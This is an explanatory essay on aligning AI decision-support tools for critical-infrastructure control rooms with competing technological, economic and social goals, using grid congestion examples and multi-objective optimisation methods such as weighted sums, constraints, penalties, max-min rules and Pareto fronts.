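# Aligning AI decision support in critical infrastructure with social, technological and economic goals

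## What does it mean to align a decision-support system with several goals at once?

Critical infrastructure means the networks whose failure endangers safety, health or the economy, such as electricity, rail, air traffic control and water. Operators in control rooms run these networks, and AI systems have begun to advise them. These AI systems are decision-support systems, which propose or rank actions while a human operator makes the final decision. Aligning such a system means making its advice serve the goals it ought to serve. This would be hard even with one goal, and a power grid or a waterworks has many. Different people hold these goals, and pursuing one often works against another.

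Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, treat alignment as a relation between the thing one aligns and the standard one aligns it to. Neither is obvious in a control room.

### An overloaded line

An operator of a high-voltage grid may see wind power exceed the forecast and the load on one line climb towards its thermal limit, the point at which the line overheats. Engineers track the ratio of load to limit. When the ratio is close to one, the line has almost no spare capacity, and a persistent overload may disconnect it, as *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains. Its power then shifts to neighbouring lines. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) warns that such congestion can cause cascading failures and a large-scale blackout.

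Grid companies try to act well before that point. They follow the N-1 security rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. A line can therefore be a problem even when its present load is harmless, because the failure of another line would push it over its limit. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires every company that runs a transmission grid to simulate such losses at least every 15 minutes.

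*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) lists four remedies available to the operator. The operator can change the topology, which means opening and closing switches in substations so that power takes other paths, or redispatch, which means paying generators to change their output. It can also curtail renewable production or store energy. The EU regulation's list of remedies also includes load shedding, the deliberate cutting of supply to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

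These remedies interact. A switch that relieves one line sends power over others, and a change in generation now affects the choices open an hour later. Even a small test grid allows a large number of switching combinations. Operators have mostly searched for remedies by hand, using simulations and experience. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, a presentation on AI assistants for control rooms, notes that conventional tools can be too slow for choosing a topology in real time. These difficulties have led to interest in software that searches for remedies and proposes them to operators.

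Full automation would let that software operate the switches itself, while decision support lets an operator refuse its recommendations. EU grid law already contains such an arrangement without any AI. Under the European Commission's regulation, regional coordination bodies issue recommendations, and each grid company decides whether to follow them and stays responsible for the security of its own area.

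A right of refusal protects only against bad advice that the operator can recognise. The software shows a few of the thousands of possible combinations, and an operator with 15 minutes is unlikely to reconstruct the rest. Alignment therefore has to cover all of the advice, including which plans the software shows or omits, their order, and the information beside them. GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a working grid control room, offers operators a range of plans instead of one recommendation. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, its developers nonetheless kept the first version's scope narrow for the sake of speed, and other kinds of remedy have yet to be included.

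### Technological, economic and social goals

Technological goals concern the condition of the network and its equipment. The main one in electricity is N-1 security. Another is limiting wear, because switches age with use. The EU regulation also requires grid companies to consider the risk that a topology change itself causes a failure or a short circuit. A plan that relieves a line may therefore still be poor if it takes twelve switching steps.

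Economic goals concern money. Grid companies in the EU spent €4.3 billion in 2024 on 60 terawatt-hours of remedial actions against congestion, according to *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management*, a report by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. That is about €72 per megawatt-hour, for roughly as much electricity as Austria consumes in a year. Customers pay such costs through the network charges on their bills.

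Social goals concern effects on people, including who loses supply and for how long, how that affects their health, and whether they trust the utility afterwards. Zherdev, Mateeva and colleagues asked energy and water utilities about such effects in *Aligning social, environmental, and economic externalities of critical infrastructures*. They held eight interviews with utility representatives and other experts between March and June 2025, and drew on twelve survey answers from utility employees. The utilities put hospitals first. Water companies kept explicit lists of services that must not stop, while energy companies spoke more of equal access, and both wanted to protect vulnerable groups. On trust, survey respondents worried about biased algorithms and manipulated forecasts in a tool for predicting demand. Reducing pollution is also a social goal, because pollution harms people who neither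 buy nor sell the service.

This evidence is thin because the respondents came from partners in the project that developed the tools under study, and there was no comparison group. It is a fair guide to the goals that utilities say they have, but eight interviews cannot establish how utilities act when two of those goals conflict.

Some goals belong to more than one class. Reliability, for example, means N-1 security and spare capacity to an engineer. It is also an economic good with a price. EU countries spent €12 billion in 2025 on measures to support security of supply, such as payments for keeping power stations available, according to ACER's *EU spending on electricity support measures reaches €12 billion in 2025*. For a patient on a ventilator at home, reliability is a matter of health.

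Zherdev and colleagues draw on the economics of public goods to point out that one customer's use of the grid takes nothing from another's until demand peaks. The grid then becomes a common-pool resource, which is open to everyone but depleted by each user. Conflict over who gets supply is therefore sharpest when operators most need advice. If a designer represents reliability as a single number, such as the total energy that customers did not receive, that number captures part of the technological goal and part of the economic one but leaves out which customers went without.

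Effects also differ in reach. Zherdev and colleagues want assessments of utilities to cover the micro, local, regional and national scales. On the windy afternoon, the micro scale is the household with the ventilator. The local scale might be a district whose water pumps stop when its lights go out, since a failure in one utility easily impairs another. Farms without irrigation or a resort without guests would be regional losses, and a cascading failure across the grid would be a national one.

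A plan can look good at one scale and bad at another, and the law sometimes favours one over the other. The European Commission's regulation allows the grid company to decline remedies that cost money when a security problem has only local consequences and needs no coordination with neighbours. This may well be sensible for the system as a whole, but the people in the affected area bear the extra risk.

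### Whose goals

Classifying goals as social, technological or economic does not settle whose goals they are. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues the goals of the entity operating it, from social alignment, in which it pursues the broader goals of society and takes account of everyone it affects. For simplicity, they treat a system's creator, operator and controller as a single party, while noting that these could be different entities. In critical infrastructure they usually are different, since the engineer on shift did not buy the software and does not own the grid. It therefore helps to treat the operator's intention, the owner's interest and the interest of everyone affected as separate targets.

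The most natural goal for an assistant is to do what its operator intends, and the operator is best placed to notice when it doesn't. But *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that people can form irrational, misinformed or harmful intentions, which is a reason to limit how far a system should follow them. For example, an operator who does not know that a hospital's back-up generator is out of service may, in good faith, ask for a plan that puts the hospital at risk.

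The owner's interest is hard to define. Most of the people Zherdev and colleagues interviewed represented publicly owned monopolies, and all the companies named reliable service as a core responsibility, but those in the energy sector also reported pressure on margins and capacity. An owner with a budget will tend to prefer a cheap plan, while the operator who has to carry it out and answer for it will tend to prefer a simple one.

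The residents may want neither. Suppose the cheap plan relieves the overloaded line by switching a town onto a single supply line for the evening. The plan costs nothing, takes two switching steps and will probably go well, so the owner and the operator are both content. But the town bears a risk that nobody accounts for. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction.

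A decision-support system also fails if it serves the public at the operator's expense. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes misalignment as favouring one party to the detriment of another, and one of its cases is society gaining at the user's expense. In a control room, a system might recommend a plan that spreads risk fairly across the region but requires thirty switching steps in ten minutes, with the operator blamed for any mistake.

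Failures of direct and social alignment need different remedies. According to Korinek and Balwit, direct alignment can fail when the people in charge work out what they want, when they convey it to the system, or when the system turns it into action. Engineers can work on all three by improving the implementation. A failure of social alignment typically comes from a conflict between the goals of an individual party and those of the group. Debugging can't remove such a conflict, so they assign that part of the problem to governance. In a compatible argument about research, Jha and colleagues say that a system that does exactly what its developers intended can count as a success under one idea of alignment and as a failure under another.

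### Objectives, constraints and the Pareto front

In optimisation, an objective is a measured quantity that the system is designed to maximise or minimise. A constraint is a limit that an acceptable plan may not cross, whatever it gains elsewhere. A trade-off exists where improving one objective worsens another. Here are five plans for the overloaded line, with invented figures.

| Plan | Meets N-1 security | Redispatch cost | Homes on a single supply line |
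|---|---|---|---|
| A: redispatch only | yes | €80,000 | 0 |
| B: switching at two substations | yes | €0 | 30,000 |
| C: switching at one substation, some redispatch | yes | €30,000 | 8,000 |
| D: as C, but with a more expensive power station | yes | €50,000 | 8,000 |
| E: no action | no | €0 | 0 |

Plan B meets the N-1 rule because the rule, as the European Commission's regulation defines it, requires the elements that remain in operation after a failure to stay within their limits. It does not guarantee that every customer keeps their power. A town supplied by a single line could lose power if that line failed, without other elements exceeding their limits, though other rules might forbid that.

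N-1 security is a constraint, so plan E is ruled out however cheap it is. Plan C exposes the same number of homes as plan D for €20,000 less, so these two objectives give no reason to prefer D. The remaining plans, A, B and C, form the Pareto front, the set of plans that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

The table does not rank those three. Choosing C over B means judging that sparing 22,000 homes an evening of relying on a single line is worth €30,000, and that judgement has to come from outside the optimisation. Korinek and Balwit argue that a complete ranking of outcomes is also unattainable in practice for society's goals in general, and that an AI system can at most follow a partial one, which settles some comparisons and leaves others open.

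The Pareto front also depends on what somebody chose to measure. Without the last column, plan B would beat A, C and D outright because it costs nothing, and software that reports the front would show the operator only plan B, with no sign of a trade-off. This omission is easy to make. The controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, from November 2026, ranks its candidate actions by predicted congestion, curtailed renewable production and redispatch cost. These measures are reasonable, but none of them identifies the customers whom an action exposes to an outage.

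Turning an objective into a constraint is also a value judgement. If the grid company decides that no plan may leave more than 10,000 homes on a single line, that limit rules out plan B, however much it would save.

### The AI4REALNET framework

AI4REALNET is a European research project that has tried to give such systems a common design across power grids, railways and air traffic. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 on a budget of just under €4 million, according to Bessa, who coordinates it from the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC. The partners include the French and Dutch grid companies RTE and TenneT, the Swiss railway company SBB, and several universities and research institutes. The project will test the design on six use cases, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation (AI4REALNET)*, a project page from ZHAW, one of the Swiss partners.

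The framework Leyli-abadi and colleagues set out in 2025 has three main roles. The AI assistant reads the state of the network, anticipates events and recommends actions. The operator weighs the recommendations and gives feedback that the assistant learns from. A regulatory officer then uses performance indicators to assess whether the decision complies with established standards.

How much the operator does depends on the mode. In the most cautious mode, the assistant may at most select options, and the human carries out every action. In the middle mode, the human and the AI can both decide and act, and each learns by observing the other. Under full AI-based control, the operator directs autonomous routines and steps in when something fails. GridOptions works only in the most cautious mode, and the paper recommends that it prove reliable before anyone tries the others.

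Under the framework, decisions "must balance trade-offs between conflicting objectives under tight time constraints", but it gives no rule for balancing them. The regulatory officer's compliance check does not provide one either, because it would pass plans A, B and C if all three met the standards.

CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, covering reliability, efficiency, workload and trust, among other things. These can show how well an assistant performs, but they don't determine how many euros a safer evening for a town is worth. The same report describes work on methods that handle several objectives and learn from preferences. These methods might eventually supply that number, but it would reflect the preferences of whoever provided the examples.

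Leyli-abadi and colleagues give operators, regulatory agents and supervisors as examples of stakeholders. Their design process draws on an EU checklist that includes societal well-being, so a developer could write the town's interest into the requirements. But customers and residents have no direct say in the decision, and their protection depends on what those requirements and the officer's standards cover.

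## How are several goals written down for a machine?

A computer cannot carry out an instruction to balance conflicting objectives, such as the one in the AI4REALNET framework, until someone turns it into numbers and a rule. The numbers measure how well each plan meets each objective, and the rule determines which plan to choose when different plans do well on different objectives. Several rules are in common use, and they can select different plans from the same measurements. Whoever chooses the rule is therefore partly deciding whose losses count and what can make up for them.

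### Plans as lists of numbers

Write X for the set of available plans and f₁, …, fₘ for the m objectives, each arranged so that a smaller value is better. Every plan x then has a list of results, or vector:

f(x) = (f₁(x), f₂(x), …, fₘ(x))

Plan x Pareto-dominates plan y if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. When each objective fᵢ is to be minimized, this means fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every i, and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for some j. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) calls a plan efficient when no other plan dominates it. The efficient plans make up the Pareto front.

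The following four plans are invented, and their letters are unrelated to those in the earlier table. A grid company is short of capacity one evening and must cut some supply. The same district is worst hit under every plan.

| Plan | Cost (thousand euros) | Supply cut in the worst-hit district | Peak line loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60% | 95% |
| B | 160 | 40% | 92% |
| C | 200 | 10% | 97% |
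| D | 90 | 5% | 112% |

Plan D costs the least and cuts the district's supply the least, but it loads a line to 112% of its capacity, so a constraint that loading may not exceed 100% rules it out. Without that constraint, D would dominate the other three plans on cost and supply. None of A, B and C dominates another, because each cheaper plan cuts supply more. From here on, loading matters only as a limit, and the choice is a trade-off between cost and the size of the cut.

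Here is what the common rules select, and what somebody has to supply before each rule works.

| Rule | What somebody must supply | Plan selected |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | a weight for each objective | A or C, never B |
| Limit on the cut, then lowest cost | the limit (here 45%) | B |
| Lexicographic order | a ranking of the objectives | A if cost comes first, C if the cut does |
| Max-min rule | a common scale for the objectives | B |
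| Nonlinear utility function | the function | any of the three |
| Whole Pareto front | only the list of objectives | A, B and C, for a person to choose from |

### When one decision leads to the next

Operators make sequences of decisions, and a switch that helps at six o'clock may cause trouble at seven. Such sequences are usually modelled as a Markov decision process, in which the next state of the system depends only on the present state and action. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a version with several objectives. It has a set S of states (for a grid, the line loads, switch positions and forecasts), a set A of actions, a function T that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution μ over starting states, a discount factor γ that makes later results count for less, and a reward function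 R. At each step, R returns a vector r with one number for each objective, instead of the single number, or scalar reward, of the ordinary model. Larger rewards are better, so money spent enters with a minus sign.

A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted total of the reward vectors:

V^π = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

A policy's value is also a vector. One policy may have the higher value for cost and another for supply, so values only partially order policies, as dominance does with single plans. To rank policies fully, a designer needs a utility function u that turns the vector into one number.

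The model also adds up results over time, which suits cost but not peak loading on a grid. A day at a steady 50% loading gives a larger total than a day at 30% with one spell at 112%, though only the second day overloads the line. A designer has to count overloads instead, or include the day's highest loading so far in the state.

### The weighted sum and the plan it cannot find

The weighted sum is the simplest way to get a single number. It selects the plan with the smallest value of

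w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₘfₘ(x)

where the weights w₁, …, wₘ are positive. Only their ratios matter, so give each thousand euros a weight of 1 and each percentage point of the cut a weight of w. Plan A then scores 100 + 60w, plan B scores 160 + 40w, and plan C scores 200 + 10w.

B beats A only if 160 + 40w is less than 100 + 60w, which requires w to be above 3. B beats C only if 160 + 40w is less than 200 + 10w, which requires w to be below 4/3. No number satisfies both conditions, so no weights make B the best plan. A is best when w is below 2, and C is best when w is above 2. At exactly 2, A and C tie at 220, while B totals 240.

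On a graph with cost on one axis and the cut on the other, a straight line from A to C passes through a cut of 30% at B's cost of 160. B's cut is 40%, so B lies on the worse side of the line. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a ruler, held at an angle fixed by the weights, towards the corner where both objectives are low and keeping the last plan it touches, which is always A or C.

*ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on a chat interface for this kind of optimisation, calls plans like A and C supported and plans like B unsupported. Positive weights always lead to an efficient plan, as De Weer and colleagues explain, but they can reach every efficient plan only if the front has no inward dents. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) adds that weighted sums tend to pick extreme solutions, and describes them as problematic when the shape of the front isn't known beforehand.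 On a grid, it usually isn't known. A switch is either open or closed, so the possible plans are separate points with gaps between them, and *ParetoChat* lists discrete problems among those where a weighted sum may miss efficient plans.

Dents also occur where quantities vary smoothly. De Weer and colleagues studied topology optimisation, a way of designing mechanical structures that is unrelated to grid topology. They found fronts with dents and breaks, whereas earlier work had often reported smooth curves.

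B could come first if the company also put a price on loading below the limit. B loads the lines least, so with w at 2, a price of €7,000 per percentage point of loading is enough to put it first. But this would change the company's stated goals, because the company would then be paying for spare capacity that the limit does not require.

A designer who uses a weighted sum accepts, morally, that a gain on one goal makes up for a loss on another at a constant rate. With w at 2, saving €2,000 makes up for one more percentage point of lost supply, whether the cut rises from 0 to 1% or from 59 to 60%. A district would hardly notice the first point but might feel every point beyond 50%. If the terms are the welfare of different people, this is the utilitarian rule. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) object in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that this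 rule can leave some users much worse off for the sake of overall efficiency.

A constant rate is sometimes right. Hayes and colleagues give the example of goods that a company buys and sells on an open market, where prices supply the weights. This applies to redispatch and fuel, but not to a district's evening without power, which has no market price.

### How units and scales change the weights

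JRC's *Step 6* (2019), a set of slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines a weight as how much of an advantage on one indicator offsets a disadvantage on another, not as a statement of importance, which is how people often read it. This trade-off depends on the units. Suppose a designer gives cost and the cut "equal weights" of 1. With cost in thousands of euros, A wins with 160 against 200 for B and 210 for C. With cost in millions, C wins with 10.2 against 40.16 for B and 60.1 for A, even though the designer's view of the district has not changed.

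The standard remedy is to rescale each objective so that the worst available value becomes 0 and the best becomes 1:

sᵢ(x) = (worstᵢ − fᵢ(x)) / (worstᵢ − bestᵢ)

Among the three permitted plans, cost ranges from €100,000 to €200,000 and the supply cut from 10% to 60%. Plan A therefore scores 1 on cost and 0 on supply, B scores 0.4 on both, and C scores 0 on cost and 1 on supply. These scores have no units, but weighting them equally still implies an exchange rate between cost and supply. Equal weights make a €100,000 difference in cost count the same as a 50-percentage-point difference in the cut, or €2,000 per point. This rate results from the plans the software happened to produce, not from anyone's choice.

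A plan that nobody would pick can then change the result. Suppose the software finds a fifth plan that also meets the loading limit, costs €300,000 and cuts the district's supply by 10%. C dominates this plan, but adding it doubles the range of cost, so each percentage point of the cut is worth €4,000 and C now wins with 1.5 against 1 for A. If the fifth plan instead costs €200,000 and cuts supply by 90%, it is equally useless, but the rate drops to €1,250 and A wins with 1.375 against 1 for C. A designer can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance. Choosing the ends is still a value judgement, but people can see it and argue with it.

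Changing the weights is also a poor way to steer the results. Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the reward for power output does not double the output, because outcomes may be far from proportional to the weights. In the four-plan example, raising w from 0.1 to 1.9 changes nothing, but raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 reduces the district's cut from 60% to 10% and doubles the cost.

### A limit on one objective

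Another approach is to optimise one objective and put limits on the others:

minimise fᵢ(x), subject to fⱼ(x) ≤ εⱼ for every other objective j

If the cut is limited to 45%, plans B and C remain, and B is cheaper. Any limit from 40% to just under 60% selects B. A limit of 60% or more selects A, and one from 10% to just under 40% selects C. This method can reach every efficient plan, whether or not the front is dented. De Weer and colleagues explain that it is enough to set the limits at the values the wanted plan attains.

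Limits can also be impossible to meet together. If the company promised to cut no district by more than 5%, no plan could meet both that promise and the loading limit, so the software would have nothing to recommend.

Morally, a limit resembles a right, which restricts how far others may pursue even a good goal. No saving can justify a cut of 46%. But the limit also treats a cut of 10% as no better than one of 44%, and it rules out a plan with a cut of 45.1% even if that plan costs half as much.

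### Why a large penalty is not a constraint

Programmers often replace a constraint with a penalty, which adds a large amount to a plan's score if it breaks the limit. Suppose the company sets the penalty at €20,000 for each percentage point of loading above 100%. Plan D, with loading at 112%, gets a penalty of 240 (in thousands of euros). With w at 2, its total score is 340, much worse than the 220 that A and C each score, so the penalty seems to have the same effect as the constraint.

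The company then raises w to 30 to protect residents better. D's score becomes 90 + 150 + 240 = 480, C's becomes 500, and the others are far behind. The software now recommends overloading a line because of a change that had nothing to do with line safety. A larger penalty would raise the weight at which this happens, but a large enough weight on supply can outweigh any penalty of this kind.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, make the general case against treating firm requirements this way. They prove with a simple example that sometimes no penalty leads to the solution of the constrained problem. Below a critical value the optimiser ignores the limit, and above it the optimiser meets the limit by a wide margin, with a worse result on the main objective than the limit requires. The same happens with the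 four plans. If the aim is a cut of at most 45% at the lowest cost, weights below 2 give A, which breaks the limit, and weights above 2 give C, which costs €40,000 more than B.

Their other objections to penalties are more practical. In one test, which required a neural network to work without half of its parameters, finding the right penalty took seven full training runs, while a method built for constraints can solve the same problem in one. They also worry about accountability, because others can check a stated limit and see when it is relaxed, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. Even so, they accept penalties for soft preferences, and they concede that a system that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data.

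Penalties have the advantage of always producing an answer. PJM, which manages a large multi-state grid in the United States, uses them for this reason. According to PJM's *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors*, a section of its market rules, the default penalty for exceeding a line limit within its region is $30,000 per megawatt-hour when the software works out the next day's dispatch, and $2,000 for most lines in real time. PJM's guidelines call the penalty its "willingness to pay for control". If keeping the flow within the limit would cost more than the penalty, the market solution lets the flow exceed the limit. Human dispatchers prevent most of these overloads, but *Risk Based Penalty Price Determination Procedure for Transmission* notes that some do occur on the actual grid. It also criticises charging the same penalty regardless of how an overload would affect the security of the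 system.

These prices change over time. In January 2026 PJM (2026) lowered the day-ahead dispatch penalty for six named limits to $2,000, a fifteenth of the default, because the limits made valid solutions hard to reach. PJM's rules require it to publish such changes, which partly addresses the worry about quiet tuning. There is no such requirement for a coefficient in the training code of a decision-support system.

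### Ranking the goals

A lexicographic order avoids exchange rates by ranking the objectives. The software keeps only the plans that do best on the top objective, then uses the next objective to break ties, and so on down the list. It selects A if cost ranks first and C if the cut ranks first. It never selects B, which comes second on both.

When objectives are strictly ranked, no gain on a lower one makes up for any loss on a higher one. If cost ranks first, a plan that costs one euro less is chosen even if it blacks out the whole district. Since two plans seldom cost exactly the same, the lower objectives hardly ever affect the choice.

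Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, soften this with a tolerance. Let Π₀ be the set of all policies. At each stage, the policies that survive are those whose value Jᵢ is within εᵢ of the best still available:

Πᵢ₊₁ = {π in Πᵢ : (best Jᵢ in Πᵢ) − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ}

If the company puts the cut first but accepts up to 30 percentage points more than the minimum, both C (10%) and B (40%) are acceptable, and B is the better choice because it costs less.

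This resembles a constraint, except that the tolerance is measured from the best result available that day, whereas a limit is absolute. Skalse and colleagues see this as an advantage for safety, because the designer does not need to know in advance what level of safety is attainable. But ranking can also lead to a poor choice, because plans are still compared on the top-ranked objective even when they all meet the limit. If line loading is ranked first with no tolerance, the rule selects B for its 92%, although A at 95% is within the limit and €60,000 cheaper.

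Lexicographic orders are awkward to use in learning systems. Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a policy into the next reward and the value of everything after it. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that this equation does not apply to lexicographic tasks, and that the few earlier methods lacked guarantees as a result. Skalse and colleagues do prove that their algorithms converge, but one family of them needs a tolerance smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions, which is generally unknowable beforehand. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, say that a scalar reward cannot, in general, replace the ranking.

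### Helping whatever does worst

The max-min rule selects the plan whose lowest rescaled score is highest:

maximise the smallest of s₁(x), …, sₘ(x)

A and C each have a lowest score of 0, while B's is 0.4, so B wins. De Weer and colleagues describe a closely related method, named after Pascoletti and Serafini, that starts from a reference point and moves in a fixed direction until it meets a feasible plan. With a suitable reference point, it can find any efficient plan. It also always finds a plan, whereas setting a limit can rule out every plan.

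The rule's choice does depend on the scale, though. If we bring back the useless plan that costs €300,000, C's lowest score rises from 0 to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.4, so the rule now selects C.

Writers on fairness often connect max-min with the philosopher John Rawls. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of methods, describes the rule as maximising the welfare of the worst-off individual or social class. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, trace it to Rawls's principle that a society may accept inequality only to the extent that it benefits the worst-off. Both descriptions concern people, but the calculation above compared a budget with a power cut. Choosing B because it does tolerably on both objectives is a compromise, and there is no particular reason to consider it fair to anybody. Hayes and colleagues similarly criticise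 methods that treat objectives as if they were agents bargaining with each other.

Max-min applied to the districts themselves ranks plans only by their deepest cut, so it selects C, whatever the cost. The column for the worst-hit district already records only the deepest cut, so a plan that cuts one district by 40% gets the same entry as a plan that cuts ten districts by 40%. Chen and Hooker describe a refinement, leximax, which helps the worst off first, then the second worst off, and so on, but takes a series of optimisations instead of one.

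### Utility functions that bend

All these rules are rather rigid, and a nonlinear utility function allows something in between. Suppose the district can keep its clinic and water pumps running as long as the cut stays at or below 45%, and that every point beyond that does serious harm. The company might then minimise

h(x) = cost + 10 × (percentage points of cut above 45)

A scores 100 + 150 = 250, B scores 160 and C scores 200, so B wins. The function works like the 45% limit, except that crossing the limit adds a penalty instead of ruling a plan out. It could also rise gently at first and steeply later. A designer with enough freedom to shape the function can make any efficient plan win, so the shape needs as much justification as any weight.

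*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) surveys functions meant for several stakeholders. One is Nash social welfare, which multiplies the stakeholders' utilities instead of adding them, so a plan that leaves anyone with almost nothing scores close to zero. Changing a scale's units doesn't affect the ranking, because doubling every score on one scale doubles every plan's product, but moving the zero point can. If the two rescaled scores stand in for utilities, B wins with 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 against 0 for A and C. Adding the €300,000 plan moves the zero point of the cost scale, and C then wins with 0.5 against 0.28 for B. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) states that weighted sums cannot capture goals like Nash welfare or max-min fairness, so it introduces a method that learns directly from the nonlinear function.

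### A good average and a bad Tuesday

Suppose the shortage recurs every day and the company alternates daily between plans A and C. The average cost is then €150,000 and the average cut is 35%. Plan B costs €160,000 with a cut of 40%, so alternating is better than B on both measures. But the district loses 60% of its supply on every day the company uses plan A.

Whether alternating is really better depends on when the utility function comes in. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two criteria:

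- Utility of the average outcome: u(E[total]), which they call scalarised expected returns.
- Average utility of the outcomes: E[u(total)], which they call expected scalarised returns.

Lower values of the function h are better. Alternating between A and C gives an average outcome of €150,000 and 35%, which scores 150 because 35% is under the threshold. B scores 160, so alternating is better by this criterion. If each day is scored separately, A days score 250 and C days score 200, which averages 225, so B is much better. The two criteria always agree with a weighted sum, so a designer who has only ever used weighted sums may never have had to choose between them.

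Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so the average matters. If every late arrival brings a fine, the commuter has to be on time every day. Cost is often like the first case, since a company can make up for an expensive Monday with a cheaper Tuesday. Losing power is more like the second, since a good supply the next day doesn't make up for an outage to a patient on a ventilator.

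This also affects how much it matters that a weighted sum misses B. A and C form what Hayes and colleagues call a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every choice of weights. If policies may be mixed at random and only averages count, then for any policy on the front, some mix of A and C is at least as good, and missing B does no harm. If each day has to be acceptable, B may be the best plan, and no choice of weights will select it.

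Siddique and colleagues apply a fairness function to expected (average) totals and show that, for a certain class of functions, the fair policies stay within the convex coverage set. They also find that policies can be fairer if they act partly at random or take past rewards into account. A policy that uses past rewards could spare a district today because it bore yesterday's cut, which seems an improvement if the burden can shift between districts. Acting at random is harder to defend where a single bad outcome would be a disaster. Hayes and colleagues rule out any reservoir policy with some chance of opening the dam gates and draining the lake, however good its other outcomes.

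Scoring each outcome separately makes learning harder when the utility function is nonlinear. The utility of a whole day then does not equal the utility of the morning plus the utility of the afternoon, so the Bellman equation again does not hold, and many standard learning methods that rely on it fail.

### Returning the whole front

The remaining option is to apply no rule and give the operator A, B and C with their figures. Hayes and colleagues call this the decision support scenario, and recommend it when preferences are unknown or hard to state. In their example of a reservoir, farmers want water stored for the summer and people on the shore want protection from floods. A local council or government can choose after seeing the possible policies.

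There are several arguments for keeping the goals separate instead of combining them into a single reward. An engineer who tunes a single reward by trial and error sees only some of the possible trade-offs and may settle for a mediocre one. The engineer also has to guess the preferences of someone else, such as a government. A single score is hard to interpret afterwards, because an operator can't tell from "a 3.451 reduction in value" whether money or supply was at stake. If the goals are kept separate, the system can compute a Pareto front, the set of plans in which no goal can be improved without worsening another. When priorities change, the operator can switch to another plan on the front without retraining the system.

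To compute the Pareto front, a designer only has to assume that less cost and less disruption are better. But the front still depends on which objectives are listed. In another of their examples, a traffic system treats pollution as one citywide figure until someone looks at a map and finds high levels around a school. The designers then have to split the pollution objective in two and compute the front again.

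Size is the bigger difficulty. Vamplew and colleagues note in their 2024 survey that most algorithms of this kind are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and that most work considers two to four. Each new objective also makes dominance rarer, because a plan must be at least as good on one more count to eliminate another, and the front therefore tends to grow. No operator can compare three thousand plans in 15 minutes, so somebody has to write a rule to filter or sort them, usually a weighted sum, a limit or a ranking.

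## Can one score stand for several goals?

Software can sort three thousand plans instantly if each plan has a single score. A single score matters even more for a system that learns by trial and error, because most learning methods use a scalar reward, one number per step. Researchers have long disagreed about whether one number can represent several goals, and part of that question now has a mathematical answer.

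### The dispute over reward

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks for keeping AI beneficial all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. On this view, alignment in general has the same structure as choosing between remedies for an overloaded line.

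Three years later, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising a reward is enough to produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it. A squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger, for example, still has to learn to find nuts, store them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. The reward is a single number, but they hold that it can represent a weighted mix of several goals, a balance between sooner and later results, and a liking or dislike of risk.

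"Reward is enough" is mainly about where abilities come from. The older idea that a scalar reward can represent every goal is called the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, one of the paper's four authors, put forward in 2004. Only the reward hypothesis matters much in a control room, because a grid company needs a score that matches its goals but doesn't need its assistant to develop general intelligence.

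In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues agreed that a scalar reward can represent a weighted sum of goals, but argued that it cannot represent some other goals, such as a lexicographic order. They also argued that a system with one score adapts badly when priorities change. Suppose a grid assistant has learned from a score in which each percentage point of lost supply counts as much as €2,000, and a heatwave leads the company to raise that rate to €6,000. An assistant that recorded only the total scores cannot tell which of its past decisions would have done well at the new rate, so it has to learn again, whereas one that recorded cost and lost supply separately can rescore those decisions immediately.

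A single score can still handle some changes in priorities. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) favours keeping goals separate, but concedes that several goals do not by themselves refute the reward hypothesis. A fixed function can combine the goals, and weights that change with circumstances can become part of the state. For example, a designer could add the temperature to the state and make lost supply count for more on hot days. This works only for changes the designer foresaw.

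### Harsanyi's theorem

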